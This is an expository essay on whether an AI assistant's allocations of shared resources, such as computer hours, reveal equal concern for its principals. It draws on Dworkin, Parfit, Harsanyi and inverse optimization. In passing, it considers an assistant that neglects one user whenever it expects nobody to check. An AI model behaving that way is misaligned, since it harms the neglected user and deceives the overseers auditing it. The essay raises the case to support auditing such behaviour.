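# Inferring equal concern from an AI system's allocation behavior

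## What would it mean for an AI system to weigh its principals' interests equally?

An AI assistant that works for several people will sometimes have to divide a resource when there is less of it than they could all use. Suppose an assistant has 12 hours of time on a shared computer to divide between two users, A and B, who each have a job waiting. It could give each of them 6 hours, give A 8 and B 4, or give all 12 to one of them. How many hours each user gets is a separate question from whether the assistant gives their interests equal importance, though the hours may be all that A and B see. Philosophers have debated the same distinction for parents and governments, and the law has had to address it for trustees.

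A and B are the assistant's *principals*, the people or organisations on whose behalf it acts. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) uses the word in its legal sense, for someone to whom a trusted agent owes loyalty and care, and does not count every user as a principal. For example, a medical AI might have patients as its principals but take instructions from operators who are not. We need to establish who the principals are before we can ask whether the system weighs their interests equally.

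An *allocation* is a division of a limited resource among the principals. Here it is a pair of numbers, $x_A$ and $x_B$, that add up to 12. A principal's *benefit* is how much a given share improves that principal's situation on some stated scale, and $u_A(x_A)$ stands for the benefit A gets from $x_A$ hours. A *weight* is the factor by which the system multiplies one principal's benefit when it compares it with another's. An *aggregation rule* is the way the system combines the weighted benefits into one ranking of allocations. The simplest rule adds them:

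$$W = w_A\,u_A(x_A) + w_B\,u_B(x_B)$$

W is the benefit A gets from A's hours multiplied by A's weight, $w_A$, plus the benefit B gets from B's hours multiplied by B's weight, $w_B$. The assistant picks the division of the 12 hours with the highest W. If the weights are equal, a unit of benefit counts the same whoever receives it. If $w_A$ is twice $w_B$, one unit for A counts as much as two for B. This calculation makes the large assumption that the two people's benefits can be measured on a common scale.

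### Equal shares and equal concern

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished equal treatment from treatment as an equal in a February 1976 essay in The New York Review of Books. He was writing about DeFunis, an applicant whom the University of Washington's law school had rejected under a policy that favoured minority candidates. Equal treatment is an equal distribution of some opportunity, resource or burden, as when every citizen has one vote. Treatment as an equal means receiving the same respect and concern as anyone else, whatever share results. Dworkin gives the example of a parent who has one dose of a drug left and two children with the same disease, which is killing one and making the other uncomfortable. A parent who flips a coin for the dose gives the children equal chances but does not show them equal concern.

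Dworkin held that treatment as an equal is the fundamental right and that it requires equal treatment only in some circumstances. On this view, DeFunis had a right that the school treat his interests "as fully and sympathetically as the interests of any others" when it chose its admission standards, but he had no right to a place. The school could do that and still turn him away, because a gain to the community may outweigh a loss that the school has fully counted. So giving B none of the 12 hours does not by itself establish that the assistant cared less about B.

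One reader, Michael Winger, objected that giving medicine to the child who needs it most is merely rational and has nothing to do with equality. Dworkin replied in The New York Review of Books that July. He wrote that a parent who cares much more for one child could rationally give that child the dose even if the other needed it somewhat more, but would not be treating the two as equals. In terms of the weighted sum, the partial parent maximises W correctly but uses a larger weight for the favourite, so consistency and competence are not evidence of equal weights.

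The philosopher Peter Singer defended a closely related idea in *Practical Ethics* (1979). His principle of equal consideration of interests is that people should give equal weight to the like interests of everyone their decision affects. He too used a medical case, in which a rescuer with two shots of morphine finds one earthquake victim in agony and another in slight pain. The rescuer should give both shots to the victim in agony, because even the second shot would relieve more pain there than it would in the other victim. The weighted sum fits Singer's wording closely because it separates the size of an interest from whose interest it is. For the assistant, *equal concern* means giving the same benefit the same importance whichever principal receives it.

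### Equal weights under different rules

Setting $w_A = w_B$ does not determine how the assistant should divide the hours. Suppose A and B both start at zero, and each hour gives A 2 units of benefit and B 1 unit. An assistant that maximizes total benefit will give A all the hours.

An assistant might instead give priority to whoever is worse off. Derek Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, called this the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." He left open how much more. One simple version adds the square roots of the benefits, so that each further unit counts for less the more a person already has. The best allocation is then 8 hours for A and 4 for B, where the roots add up to 6, compared with about 5.9 for an even split and 4.9 for giving A all 12. An assistant that tries only to raise the lowest benefit will give B the larger share, so that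 A and B gain the same amount.

| Aggregation rule, with equal weights | Hours to A | Hours to B | A's benefit | B's benefit | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summing | 12 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Priority to the worse off (square roots) | 8 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Maximising the lowest benefit | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

These rules differ in nearly every other way, but none of them depends on which user is A and which is B. If the two users exchange jobs, so that B now gains 2 units an hour and A gains 1, their shares swap in every row of the table. A rule has this property, *swap invariance*, if two principals who exchange circumstances also exchange shares. Economists call it anonymity. An assistant that gave A 8 hours when A had the more productive job, but gave B only 6 when B had it, would lack the property whichever rule it otherwise followed.

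Swap invariance depends heavily on which features count as "circumstances". The gain per hour clearly counts and a user's name clearly does not, but other features are harder to classify. Dworkin argued that a law school could consider an applicant's race where this served the community and made it more equal, while DeFunis's supporters held that using race as a criterion was wrong in principle. Anyone who tests for swap invariance has to decide which features may affect the allocation, and should do so before seeing the results.

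The Priority View is hard to count as a form of equal concern because, as Parfit himself wrote, its supporters do not give equal weight to equal benefits. They give a benefit more weight when it goes to someone badly off. Kelleher (2015), in *Health Inequalities and Relational Egalitarianism*, responds to this difficulty using a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel imagined having one healthy child and one with a painful disability. Moving to a city would get treatment for the disabled child, while moving to a suburb would give the healthy child a larger benefit. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child. Parfit read this as priority for the worse off and not as a belief in equality, but Kelleher replies that the parent loves both children equally and, for that very reason, attends first to the one in greater need. The extra weight depends on the child's position, so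 it would have gone to the other child if that child had been the disabled one. On this reading, "the same benefit" means the same gain to someone equally well off, and the definition of equal concern needs that meaning if it is to cover more than summing.

Dworkin would have rejected the summing rule in the table. In *Justice for Hedgehogs*, he argued that summing shows concern for a commodity rather than for persons. Parents who spent their whole education budget on the children likely to earn most, for example, would not be treating each child's life as equally important. Carl Knight replies in *Justice for Foxes* that this example depends on money, which is only a means, whereas a utilitarian counts each child's happiness. He then compares giving 2 units to everyone with giving 1 unit to half the population and 5 to the other half. The people who get 1 can object to the unequal option,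 but if everyone gets 2, the others can fairly ask why their loss of 3 units matters less than someone else's gain of 1. Knight also denies that equal concern is only a matter of raising the lowest benefit, because that rule would rank 2 for everyone above 1.9999 for half and 10 for the rest.

Knight concludes that equal concern has two aspects, which sometimes diverge. His case rests on intuitions about examples, which some readers may not share. But the disagreement is enough to show that we can't infer unequal concern merely from whether an assistant sums its principals' interests. Benthall and Shekman treat the choice of aggregation rule for an AI system as an ethical decision for its designers. They also allow for systems that rank only some outcomes against each other.

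Swap invariance is too weak to amount to equal concern. Dworkin's coin flip is swap invariant, because each child gets an even chance of the drug whichever one is dying. So is his example of a law school that picks a few middle-class students by lot and charges them double to pay for scholarships. He thought this violated their right to equality, because the school could have raised the same money by spreading the cost. An assistant that aimed only to equalize people's gains would also be swap invariant. If B's job crashed and no amount of computing could help, it would leave all 12 hours idle so that A gained nothing either. Parfit calls the general version of this worry the Levelling Down Objection. Equal concern requires an assistant to ignore who people are and also to base their shares on what the hours would do for them.

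### Why the split does not reveal the concern

None of the equal-weight rules in the table produces an *equal split*, the allocation that gives every principal the same amount. In the 8–4 division, for example, equal concern leads to unequal shares. Under the square-root rule, the assistant would have to favour B to reach 6–6. If it counts each unit of B's benefit double before taking roots, an hour is worth 2 weighted units in either place, and the best allocation is 6 hours each. A and B would then see an even division from an assistant that gives B twice as much weight as A, which suggests that many different weightings can fit a single allocation.

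An even split may also involve no weighing of interests. Parfit notes that when people can easily divide a publicly owned good, unequal shares invite a reasonable suspicion of favouritism, so equal division is a sensible default. An assistant rewarded in training for avoiding complaints might hand out 6 and 6 every night without examining either job.

Trustees face a version of this problem when they manage property for several beneficiaries. The law requires them to be impartial, a duty that Benthall and Shekman describe as part of the wider duty of loyalty. Trustees must not let self-interest or favouritism influence how they balance the beneficiaries' interests, but they need not treat the beneficiaries equally and otherwise have a good deal of discretion. Corporate directors, who have the same duty, may change the weight they give to different classes of shareholders as circumstances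 change. The agent should look to the purpose of the relationship for guidance on the balance.

Under this standard, an assistant dividing the 12 hours would be wrong to give A more time because A's subscription earned more for the company running the assistant. It might well be allowed to give B's interests extra weight if the two users had set up the shared computer mainly to finish B's project. The duty is therefore looser than equal concern, and it applies more to the reasons for a division than to the division itself. It is unsettled how far the duty binds AI systems, as Benthall and Shekman acknowledge about fiduciary duties in general.

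### What "actually weighs" could mean

A programmer who wrote the weighted sum into an assistant could read $w_A$ and $w_B$ from the code. But a modern assistant is a neural network trained on data, and it may learn its behaviour without anyone specifying these weights. So the claim that it "actually weighs" A and B equally can mean quite different things.

In the most modest sense, weighing principals' interests equally means showing a stable pattern of choice. Across many cases, including unfamiliar ones, the assistant divides resources much as it would if it were applying equal weights under some aggregation rule. Dworkin, whom Kelleher quotes on the point, similarly asked a legitimate government to act "as if" the impact of its policies on every citizen's life were equally important.

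A stronger claim concerns how the system computes its choice. As a network processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called *activations*. Some of these might represent how much B's benefit counts, and changing them might change B's share. This causal effect is essential, because a number that merely correlates with the choice plays no part in the weighing. An assistant could show the pattern without containing any such quantity, for instance by imitating fair divisions in its training data.

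In its most demanding sense, equal concern means caring about people for their own sake. Kelleher calls equal concern a "supply-side" requirement because it primarily governs the attitudes and dispositions of whoever provides the benefits, rather than the pattern of benefits people end up with. This makes sense for a parent or a political community. It is much harder to say whether a trained model has such attitudes, but equal concern as defined here does not depend on the answer, since a trustee can be scrupulously impartial towards beneficiaries for whom she feels nothing.

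Allocations bear most directly on the pattern of choice. A reliable failure of swap invariance counts against equal concern under any of the rules in the table, and an investigator can detect it without knowing which rule the assistant follows. A pass is weaker evidence, because the coin flip and the automatic 6–6 split also pass. To estimate the weights, the investigator must state a scale of benefit and an aggregation rule. Even then, many different goals can make the same conduct optimal, as Benthall and Shekman observe of attempts to infer goals from behaviour. Allocations are only indirect evidence about the internal computation. They can also count against a claim that the assistant cares about A and B, for example if it neglects B whenever it has reason to think that nobody will check. They could hardly establish that it cares, since an indifferent assistant with good training in fair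 division might give A and B exactly the same hours as a devoted one.

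## How can different weightings produce the same allocation?

Suppose an investigator knows only that the assistant gave A 8 of the 12 hours and B 4, and wants to infer the weights. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) reviews the mathematics of such problems. Inverse optimization looks for an objective that would make a given decision the best one, or nearly so, whereas ordinary optimization starts with the objective. Often several objectives meet this condition. *Identification* is the question of whether the available data fit only one set of weights or many.

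### Weight multiplied by benefit

The earlier examples treated every hour as equally useful to the user who got it. More often, extra hours help less the more of them a user already has. A common way to represent this is with a logarithm:

$$u_i(x_i) = a_i \ln x_i$$

Here $a_i$ is a benefit factor, which is larger for a user who gains more from computing time. Each doubling of a user's hours adds the same benefit for that user, so going from 4 hours to 8 is worth as much as going from 1 to 2. When a user has $x_i$ hours, a little more time adds benefit at a rate of $a_i/x_i$ per hour.

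An assistant that sums weighted benefits will look for the division of the 12 hours that maximises

$$W = w_A a_A \ln x_A + w_B a_B \ln x_B$$

At the best division, moving a minute from one user to the other can't raise W. The last minute must therefore add the same weighted benefit in both places, so $w_A a_A / x_A = w_B a_B / x_B$. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{x_A}{x_B} = \frac{w_A a_A}{w_B a_B}$$

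The weight and the benefit factor appear only as a product. From the 8–4 division, the investigator learns that A's product is twice B's, but not how much of that factor of 2 comes from the weights. At least three quite different assistants would make this choice:

| Assistant | Weights, A:B | Benefit factors, A:B | Products, A:B | Hours to A and B | Hours if the benefit factors were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
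| Equal weights | 1:1 | 2:1 | 2:1 | 8 and 4 | 6 and 6 |
| Favours A | 2:1 | 1:1 | 2:1 | 8 and 4 | 8 and 4 |
| Favours B | 1:2 | 4:1 | 4:2 | 8 and 4 | 4 and 8 |

The assistant that favours B gives B half as many hours as A, even though it counts each unit of B's benefit double. If A and B later bring jobs that gain equally from computing time, the three assistants will divide the same 12 hours in three different ways, as the last column shows, and the earlier 8–4 divisions can't be used to predict which division each will choose. Changing the total would not have distinguished the assistants here, since all three would divide 24 hours 16–8, although varying the budget can be informative when benefits follow other curves. A government's choice of which households to help also depends on the product of weight and benefit, as in Mexico's anti-poverty programme.

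Clifton (2021), in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, describes a similar problem in which two motives add instead of multiplying. He calls a model unidentifiable if several candidate models produce the same distribution of observable behaviour. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with rejection leaving both with nothing. A responder might reject low offers because they dislike unfairness, or because they hope a reputation for refusing will bring better offers later. In Clifton's model, the choice depends only on the sum of the two motives. A responder with values of 0.15 for the first motive and 0.05 for the second behaves exactly like one with those values swapped, so observing more games wouldn't distinguish them.

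### How much there is to go round

With a logarithmic benefit curve, the investigator can recover the size of the product, but with other curves even that is impossible. Suppose each user gains 1 unit of benefit per hour for the first 6 hours and nothing after that, because the job has finished. The table shows how an assistant that sums weighted benefits would divide different amounts of time, as long as both weights are positive.

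| Hours available | A has the larger weight | Equal weights | B has the larger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| 9 | 6 and 3 | Any division that gives each user 3 to 6 hours | 3 and 6 |
| 6 | 6 and 0 | Any division | 0 and 6 |

With 12 hours there is enough for both jobs, so the weights have no effect. An assistant that valued A's benefit a hundred times as much as B's would still give them 6 hours each. So an even split is very weak evidence of equal concern when there is enough for everyone.

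Nine hours can't meet both users' needs, and the assistant fills the needs of the more heavily weighted user first, however much heavier that user's weight is. If the weights for A and B are 1.01 and 1, a 6–3 division scores 9.06 and a 3–6 division scores 9.03. If the weights are 100 and 1, the scores are 603 and 306. The assistant chooses 6–3 both times, and the investigator sees only the choice. B's 3 hours don't show any real concern for B, because they are the hours that A can't use.

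With 6 hours B gets nothing, which is also what B would get from an assistant that gave B no weight at all.

The size of the weights doesn't affect the allocation because each useful hour is worth the same as the one before. Under the logarithm, A's next hour becomes less valuable as A's share grows, and the weights determine when it is worth only as much as B's next hour. With equal benefit factors and no ceiling, weights of 1.01 to 1 would divide 9 hours into about 4.52 for A and 4.48 for B, while weights of 100 to 1 would give A about 8.9 hours and B the remaining few minutes.

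On a graph with A's useful hours on one axis and B's on the other, the limits on the hours enclose a shape with straight sides, and an assistant that maximises a weighted sum will normally choose one of its corners. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) shows that, in general, each corner is the best choice under a cone of objectives. For the 6–3 corner, the cone contains every pair of weights in which A's weight is at least as large as B's and neither is negative.

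Asking the same question again doesn't shrink the cone of objectives that fit the decision. Ahmadi and colleagues study repeated, noisy observations of a single decision, such as a patient's daily food records. More observations improve only the estimate of the decision itself, and the bound they derive on the expected error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. An investigator could put the 9-hour problem to the assistant 10,000 times, establish beyond doubt that it chooses 6–3, and still not know whether the weights are 1.01 to 1 or 100 to 1.

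### Ties and default choices

An assistant with exactly equal weights faces a tie in the 9-hour case. Every division that gives each user between 3 and 6 hours produces 9 units of benefit, so the weighted sum is the same for all of them. The assistant needs another rule to choose between them. It might serve whichever user the request names first, or divide the hours evenly whenever it has no reason to do otherwise.

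When users gain equally from each hour, an assistant that weights them equally and sums their benefits will face ties all the time. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the best decision is unique with probability one if the coefficients of the objective are drawn at random from a continuous distribution and the possible decisions form a bounded shape with straight sides. That result does not rule out these ties, because equal weights are not a random draw but what a designer who wanted equal concern would aim for.

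A 6–3 division is therefore also compatible with equal weights. It could come from an assistant that gives both users the same importance but habitually serves the first-named user first. If the investigator swapped the names and the larger share still went to whoever was named first, the assistant would fail a test of swap invariance without valuing either user's benefit more. The habit is still arbitrary, and B might reasonably complain about it, but it is a different fault from giving B less weight. Its effect should disappear once B's job gains even slightly more per hour than A's, because there would no longer be a tie to break.

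If the assistant follows the summing rule, a division of 4.5 hours each is unusually precise evidence about its weights, because only exactly equal weights would make that division one of the best choices. But an assistant that splits everything evenly would also produce it, as would several rules that take inequality into account.

### One item for one person

Some resources don't come in hours. Suppose the shared computer can't pause a job, so one user must get the whole night. A would gain 10 units from it and B would gain 5. If an assistant that sums weighted benefits chooses A, the investigator can conclude only that

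$$10\,w_A \ge 5\,w_B, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{w_A}{w_B} \ge \frac{1}{2}$$

The assistant might give A half as much weight as B, the same weight or a hundred times as much, and still choose A. Choosing B would reveal more, because it would mean B's weight was at least twice A's. That conclusion still depends on the summing rule, because an assistant that gave priority to the worse off might choose B with equal weights if B started in a bad enough position.

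Adding more people produces more inequalities of the same kind. *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification* (Hu and Chen, 2018) considers a planner who decides which applicants receive a loan. To maximise the weighted sum, the planner multiplies each applicant's weight by what that applicant would gain, ranks the products and hands out loans from the top until they run out. If there are 100 applicants and 30 loans, an observer can infer from the result that each successful applicant's product was at least as large as that of any of the other 70, but can't infer the order within either group.

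Hu and Chen note that exaggerating the differences between the weights has no effect on yes-or-no allocations, but can matter a great deal when the planner distributes variable amounts. In the 9-hour case, the size of the weights had no effect even though hours are divisible, because each further hour brought the same benefit up to the ceiling. To infer the size of the weights, the investigator therefore needs both variable amounts and some diminishing returns.

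### Aggregation rules that agree

So far the investigator has known that the assistant adds up weighted benefits. Usually the rule is unknown too, and different rules often produce the same allocation. Suppose that A and B both start from zero and each gain 1 unit per hour, with no ceiling. An assistant that always splits time evenly gives them 6 hours each. So does one that maximises the lowest benefit, since any other division leaves somebody with less than 6 units. An assistant that maximises the sum of the square roots of the benefits also chooses this split, because moving time to the user with less raises the total. Changing the strength of its inequality aversion, the degree to which a rule gives up total benefit for a more even distribution, would not change the result. Observing how an assistant treats two users in identical circumstances therefore does little to identify its rule.

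Changing the circumstances separates these rules, though not always completely:

| Rule | Identical users | A starts with 4 units of benefit | A gains 3 units per hour and B gains 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| Maximise the lowest benefit, with equal weights | 6 and 6 | 4 and 8 | 3 and 9 |
| Add square roots of benefits, with equal weights | 6 and 6 | 4 and 8 | 9 and 3 |

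If A has a head start of 4 units, both benefit-based rules give B more time, so that each user ends up with 8 units. We still can't tell the rules apart, because they differ only in how much total benefit they give up for equality, and equality requires no such sacrifice when an hour benefits both users equally. The rules produce different allocations when A gains three times as much per hour as B, as they did in the earlier case where A gained twice as much.

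The last column separates the rules only because the weights are equal. Suppose another assistant multiplies the logarithm of each person's benefit by a weight and adds the results. This rule is more averse to inequality than the square-root rule. Since $\ln(3x_A)$ equals $\ln 3 + \ln x_A$, A's threefold gain adds only a constant, and the assistant divides the hours in proportion to the weights. It chooses 9 and 3 with weights of 3:1, 6 and 6 with equal weights, and 3 and 9 with weights of 1:3, so it can match every entry in the last column. A 9–3 division might therefore come from equal weights and moderate inequality aversion, or from strong favouritism towards A and greater inequality aversion.

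This assistant's formula is also almost the same as the one that began with $a_i \ln x_i$, but the curve there described how much the users gained from extra hours, while here it describes how the assistant ranks distributions of benefit. Someone who sees only the hours can't tell whether the curve comes from the users' gains or the assistant's ranking.

### Weights for any set of decisions

Under certain assumptions, an investigator can find weights to justify any allocation, as Hu and Chen (2019) prove in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*. They consider a classifier, a program that sorts people into two groups, such as applicants who will get a loan and applicants who won't. Developers typically train it to make as few errors as possible, without considering the applicants' welfare. Hu and Chen show that for any set of classifications produced this way, there are welfare weights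 that would lead a planner to choose exactly the same outcomes.

The proof reads the condition for the best division backwards. At an optimum, the weight multiplied by the gain from a little more of the resource must be the same for everyone. If $m_i$ is person i's gain and $k$ is a constant that depends on the budget, then

$$w_i = \frac{k}{m_i}$$

The investigator can take any allocation, work out what each person would gain from slightly more, and give the largest weights to those who would gain least. In the 12-hour case with benefit factors of 2:1, both users would gain the same from another minute after an 8–4 division, so the formula gives them equal weights. For yes-or-no decisions, Hu and Chen replace $m_i$ with the total gain from receiving the good.

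Suppose a lender has one loan and three applicants, who would gain 4, 2 and 1 units, and it lends to the applicant who would gain 1. If the gains are weighted by 1, 2 and 4 respectively, all three weighted gains equal 4. The planner is then indifferent, and the lender's choice is one of three optimal choices. If the last weight rises to 5, or to 500, the lender's choice becomes the only optimal one. The formula therefore gives just one of many sets of weights under which the lender's choice is optimal, and under many of the others it is the only optimal choice.

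The result assumes that the planner adds up weighted benefits and has a fixed budget. It also assumes that everyone has the same benefit function, so two people gain different benefits from the same amount only if they differ in an attribute the function includes, such as income. Finally, it assumes that more of the good always helps, but each addition helps no more than the last. The proof doesn't rely on the fact that the classifier was minimising errors, so an investigator could find weights just as easily for a lender that approved people in alphabetical order.

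Without these assumptions, some allocations fit no sensible weights. *Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization* (2017) discusses an existing method for recovering the weights on several objectives from one solution. If no weights would make the solution optimal, the method returns zero for all of them. For example, no sensible weights fit an assistant that gives A and B 5 hours each and leaves 2 hours idle when both could still use them. An investigator can therefore use allocations to refute the claim that an assistant maximises a weighted sum of its principals' benefits, but only if the investigator knows how the principals would have benefited from the hours.

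The weights in the proposition also mean something narrower than equal or unequal concern. Hu and Chen show that the rule of maximising the lowest benefit can be written as a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 for the worst-off person and 0 for everyone else. The rule would give the same weight to anyone who became the worst off, so it is less partial than those weights make it look. In their 2018 paper, Hu and Chen also consider borrowers who gain less from a loan the richer they are. To justify lending to a rich applicant, the planner has to give that applicant a larger weight to offset the smaller gain. A lender's decisions could imply such weights even if it looked only at the chance of repayment and never considered anyone's welfare.

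The same classifier can have equal or unequal weights, depending on what counts as a benefit. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that if the benefit to each person is a correct prediction, maximising accuracy gives everyone equal weight. If the benefit is the loan itself, Hu and Chen's formula will generally give the same applicants unequal weights. Rosenfeld and Xu conclude that accuracy is not a neutral goal, because it already includes a judgement about how to distribute value.

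Weights that fit the same allocation need not be equally plausible. If two models give the same probability to every possible observation, the data leave their relative odds unchanged, as Clifton's ultimatum game illustrates. An investigator who initially thinks equal weights are nine times as likely as weights of 100 to 1 should still think so after seeing any number of 6–6 divisions of 12 hours when nobody needs more than 6. Evidence that separates the two has to come from elsewhere, such as the assistant's training, its instructions or its behaviour in other situations. The investigator also has good reason to doubt an explanation that needs a separately adjusted weight for each of a thousand loan applicants when a single criterion, such as the chance of repayment, would account for the same approvals.

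Relying on prior beliefs is also risky, because observing allocations that don't distinguish the models can't correct a mistaken belief. Clifton imagines a proposer who is 90% confident that the responder rejects low offers only to build a reputation. The proposer then makes a low offer in a game that both know they will play only once, and the responder, who is motivated mostly by a dislike of unfairness, rejects it. Watching more of the earlier games would not have prevented this. Similarly, an investigator who assumes that A and B gain equally from computing time will see every 8–4 division as favouritism, while one who assumes that A gains twice as much will see it as equal concern.

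## On what common scale can two people's interests be given equal weight?

Even if the investigator knew everything about how A and B benefit from computing time, the assistant's weights would still depend on the choice of units. If an hour gives A 3 units of benefit and A's weight is 1, the hour adds 3 to the weighted sum. If the investigator instead recorded the benefit as 30 units and the weight as 0.1, the hour would still add 3 and the assistant would make the same choices. So "equal weights" has no meaning until someone fixes a scale for comparing the two people's benefits.

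Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, give an example in which the outcome depends on the units. A policy affects two groups of equal size. In the first, 90% of people gain 1 unit and 10% lose 1, an average gain of 0.8. In the second, 30% gain 1 and 70% lose 1, an average loss of 0.4. Adding the two averages with equal weights gives a net gain of 0.4. If the planner multiplies all the second group's numbers by 3, its average loss becomes 1.2 and the policy has a net loss of 0.4. Everyone still prefers the same option, so no data on people's choices could be used to tell which set of numbers is right.

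### Harsanyi's theorem

Economists often measure how much a person wants something by the risks that person would take to get it. Suppose A's best outcome is 12 hours and A's worst is none, and A is indifferent between 4 hours for certain and a 50% chance of all 12. Then 4 hours is halfway up A's scale. Positions on this scale are called von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. They let us compare A's gains with each other (going from 0 to 4 hours is worth as much to A as going from 4 to 12), but not with B's gains.

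The economist John Harsanyi used these utilities in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) to argue for adding up people's interests. His aggregation theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, which require them to be consistent in certain ways.
- Society's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
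- If everyone likes one option at least as much as another, so does society, and if someone also strictly prefers it, society strictly prefers it too.

Society therefore ranks options by a weighted sum of individual utilities, with a positive weight for everyone. "Society" can be a single decision-maker, such as the assistant.

Under the third premise, the assistant is indifferent between two gambles whenever A and B both are, so its utility can depend only on theirs. For all three, the utility of a gamble is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. For this to hold for every gamble, the assistant's utility must be the sum of A's and B's utilities, each multiplied by a constant (that person's weight), perhaps plus a fixed number.

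The premises don't require the weights to be equal. Karni and Weymark (2024) point out in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* that the ratio of two people's weights shows how the decision-maker converts one person's utility into the other's, but this ratio depends on which utility numbers represent each person's preferences.

### The objection from Sen and Weymark

Amartya Sen objected in 1976 that Harsanyi had not shown that these utilities measure well-being, and John Weymark later formalised the argument. A person's preferences rank the options, and any numbers that preserve the ranking represent those preferences equally well. Suppose that a person's well-being is the square of the utility in Harsanyi's formula. The assistant would then be adding the square roots of people's well-being, which is the earlier rule that gives priority to the worse off. The theorem would still hold,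 but it would no longer support simply adding up well-being.

Harsanyi thought it pointless to use these utilities to represent people's interests in the formula while refusing to call them welfare. He called this a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, largely agrees with him. She argues that before decision theory "well-being" had no single precise numerical meaning, so there was no separate quantity Harsanyi could have confused with utility.

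But Greaves accepts a further criticism, that Harsanyi's theorem establishes at most a weighted sum of utilities. Utilities derived separately from A's choices and B's choices have no common unit, even if each set measures one person's well-being perfectly. This is the more serious problem for anyone auditing an assistant, and her defence of Harsanyi does not solve it.

### The impartial observer

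Harsanyi had another argument that does produce equal weights. He imagined an observer who has to choose between social arrangements and has an equal chance of turning out to be any person in them. If there are two people, A and B, the observer judges life as A by A's preferences and life as B by B's. The value of an allocation is therefore half of A's utility plus half of B's.

To choose between 8–4 and 4–8, the observer must still know whether 4 more hours would matter more to A or to B. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, agrees that we can't add different people's utilities unless they are in the same units. He proposes an "extended utility function" with two inputs, a person's position and the psychological characteristics that explain that person's tastes. Because the characteristics account for all the differences between people, the same function applies to everyone.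 He admits that we know little about this function and will sometimes make significant errors, especially about people with very different backgrounds from ours, but he argues that these errors don't make the comparisons meaningless.

That is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks all such comparisons are nonsense, but an auditor still wouldn't know which numbers to use. Harsanyi also needs different observers to arrive at the same extended preferences. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) report in *Fair Utilitarianism* that other writers have disputed this assumption. If two observers estimate the function differently, both can give A and B equal weight and still recommend different allocations.

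### Four scales for one assistant

Suppose an auditor finds that the assistant is indifferent between saving A 2 hours of work and saving B 1 hour. This is an *exchange rate*, the number of units of benefit to one person that a system treats as equal to one unit for another. If the assistant sums weighted benefits, A's weight times the value of A's 2 hours must equal B's weight times the value of B's 1 hour. The auditor could value those hours in at least four ways:

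- **Hours saved.** An hour counts the same for everyone.
- **Each person's range.** The worst possible outcome for each user counts as 0 and the best as 1. The computer could save A at most 10 hours and B at most 5, and each user values every hour saved equally.
- **An outside welfare measure.** On a survey of well-being, each hour saved raises A's score by 1 point and B's by 4, because B is exhausted.
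- **The assistant's own estimate.** The assistant expects each hour saved to be worth 3 units to A and 4 to B.

| Scale | Value of A's 2 hours | Value of B's 1 hour | Implied weights, A:B | Whom the assistant favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours saved | 2 | 1 | 1:2 | B |
| Each person's range | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1:1 | Neither |
| Outside welfare measure | 2 | 4 | 2:1 | A |
| The assistant's own estimate | 6 | 4 | 2:3 | B, slightly |

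All four rows describe the same behaviour. The auditor could report that the assistant favours A, favours B or treats them equally, and the calculation would be correct each time.

Hours saved are easy to check, but they don't measure what the time is worth to each user. Giving equal weight to each hour favours people whose work the computer can speed up most, even if they hardly need the help. Money has a similar drawback. Economists often measure a policy's benefit to someone by the most that person could pay afterwards without being worse off than before. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey cite work by Backus and colleagues, who argue that averaging these amounts implicitly favours people with high incomes.

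Scaling by **each person's range** and adding the results is called relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derive it by weakening the conditions Kenneth Arrow used to show that no method of combining people's rankings is fully satisfactory. The main change is to let social preferences respond to how strongly people prefer things. Karni and Weymark reach the same rule by adding a condition to Harsanyi's: if two people want opposite things equally strongly and nobody else cares, society must be indifferent. They measure strength of preference on the 0–1 scale, so the weights are equal on that scale. They acknowledge that this choice of measure is an ethical assumption, which treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being even if they don't.

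The assumption gives an advantage to people who are easily satisfied. Suppose a third user, C, wants one file converted, which would save C an hour, and has no other use for the computer. That hour takes C from the worst outcome to the best, so it counts as 1, while an hour for A counts as only 0.1. An assistant that weighted everyone equally on this scale would save C one hour rather than save A 9 hours. It would do the same if C barely cared about the file, because the scale sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, however little the two differ. Defenders of the method regard this as fair, since nobody can claim more by having stronger feelings or larger ambitions. But it fits poorly with equal concern if C gains so little from the file.

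The range also depends on which outcomes the auditor includes. If a new, faster computer could save A up to 20 hours, A's 2 hours would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 on the scale. An assistant with the same exchange rate as before would now appear to give A twice B's weight. Karni and Weymark acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a new option can reverse society's ranking of two old ones. Fleurbaey and Zuber add that if people always want more and there is no upper limit, there is no best outcome to set at 1. They propose choosing units so that a little extra consumption is worth the same to everyone at the poverty line. If everyone is averse to risk, people below the line then have a stronger claim to additional resources than anyone above it.

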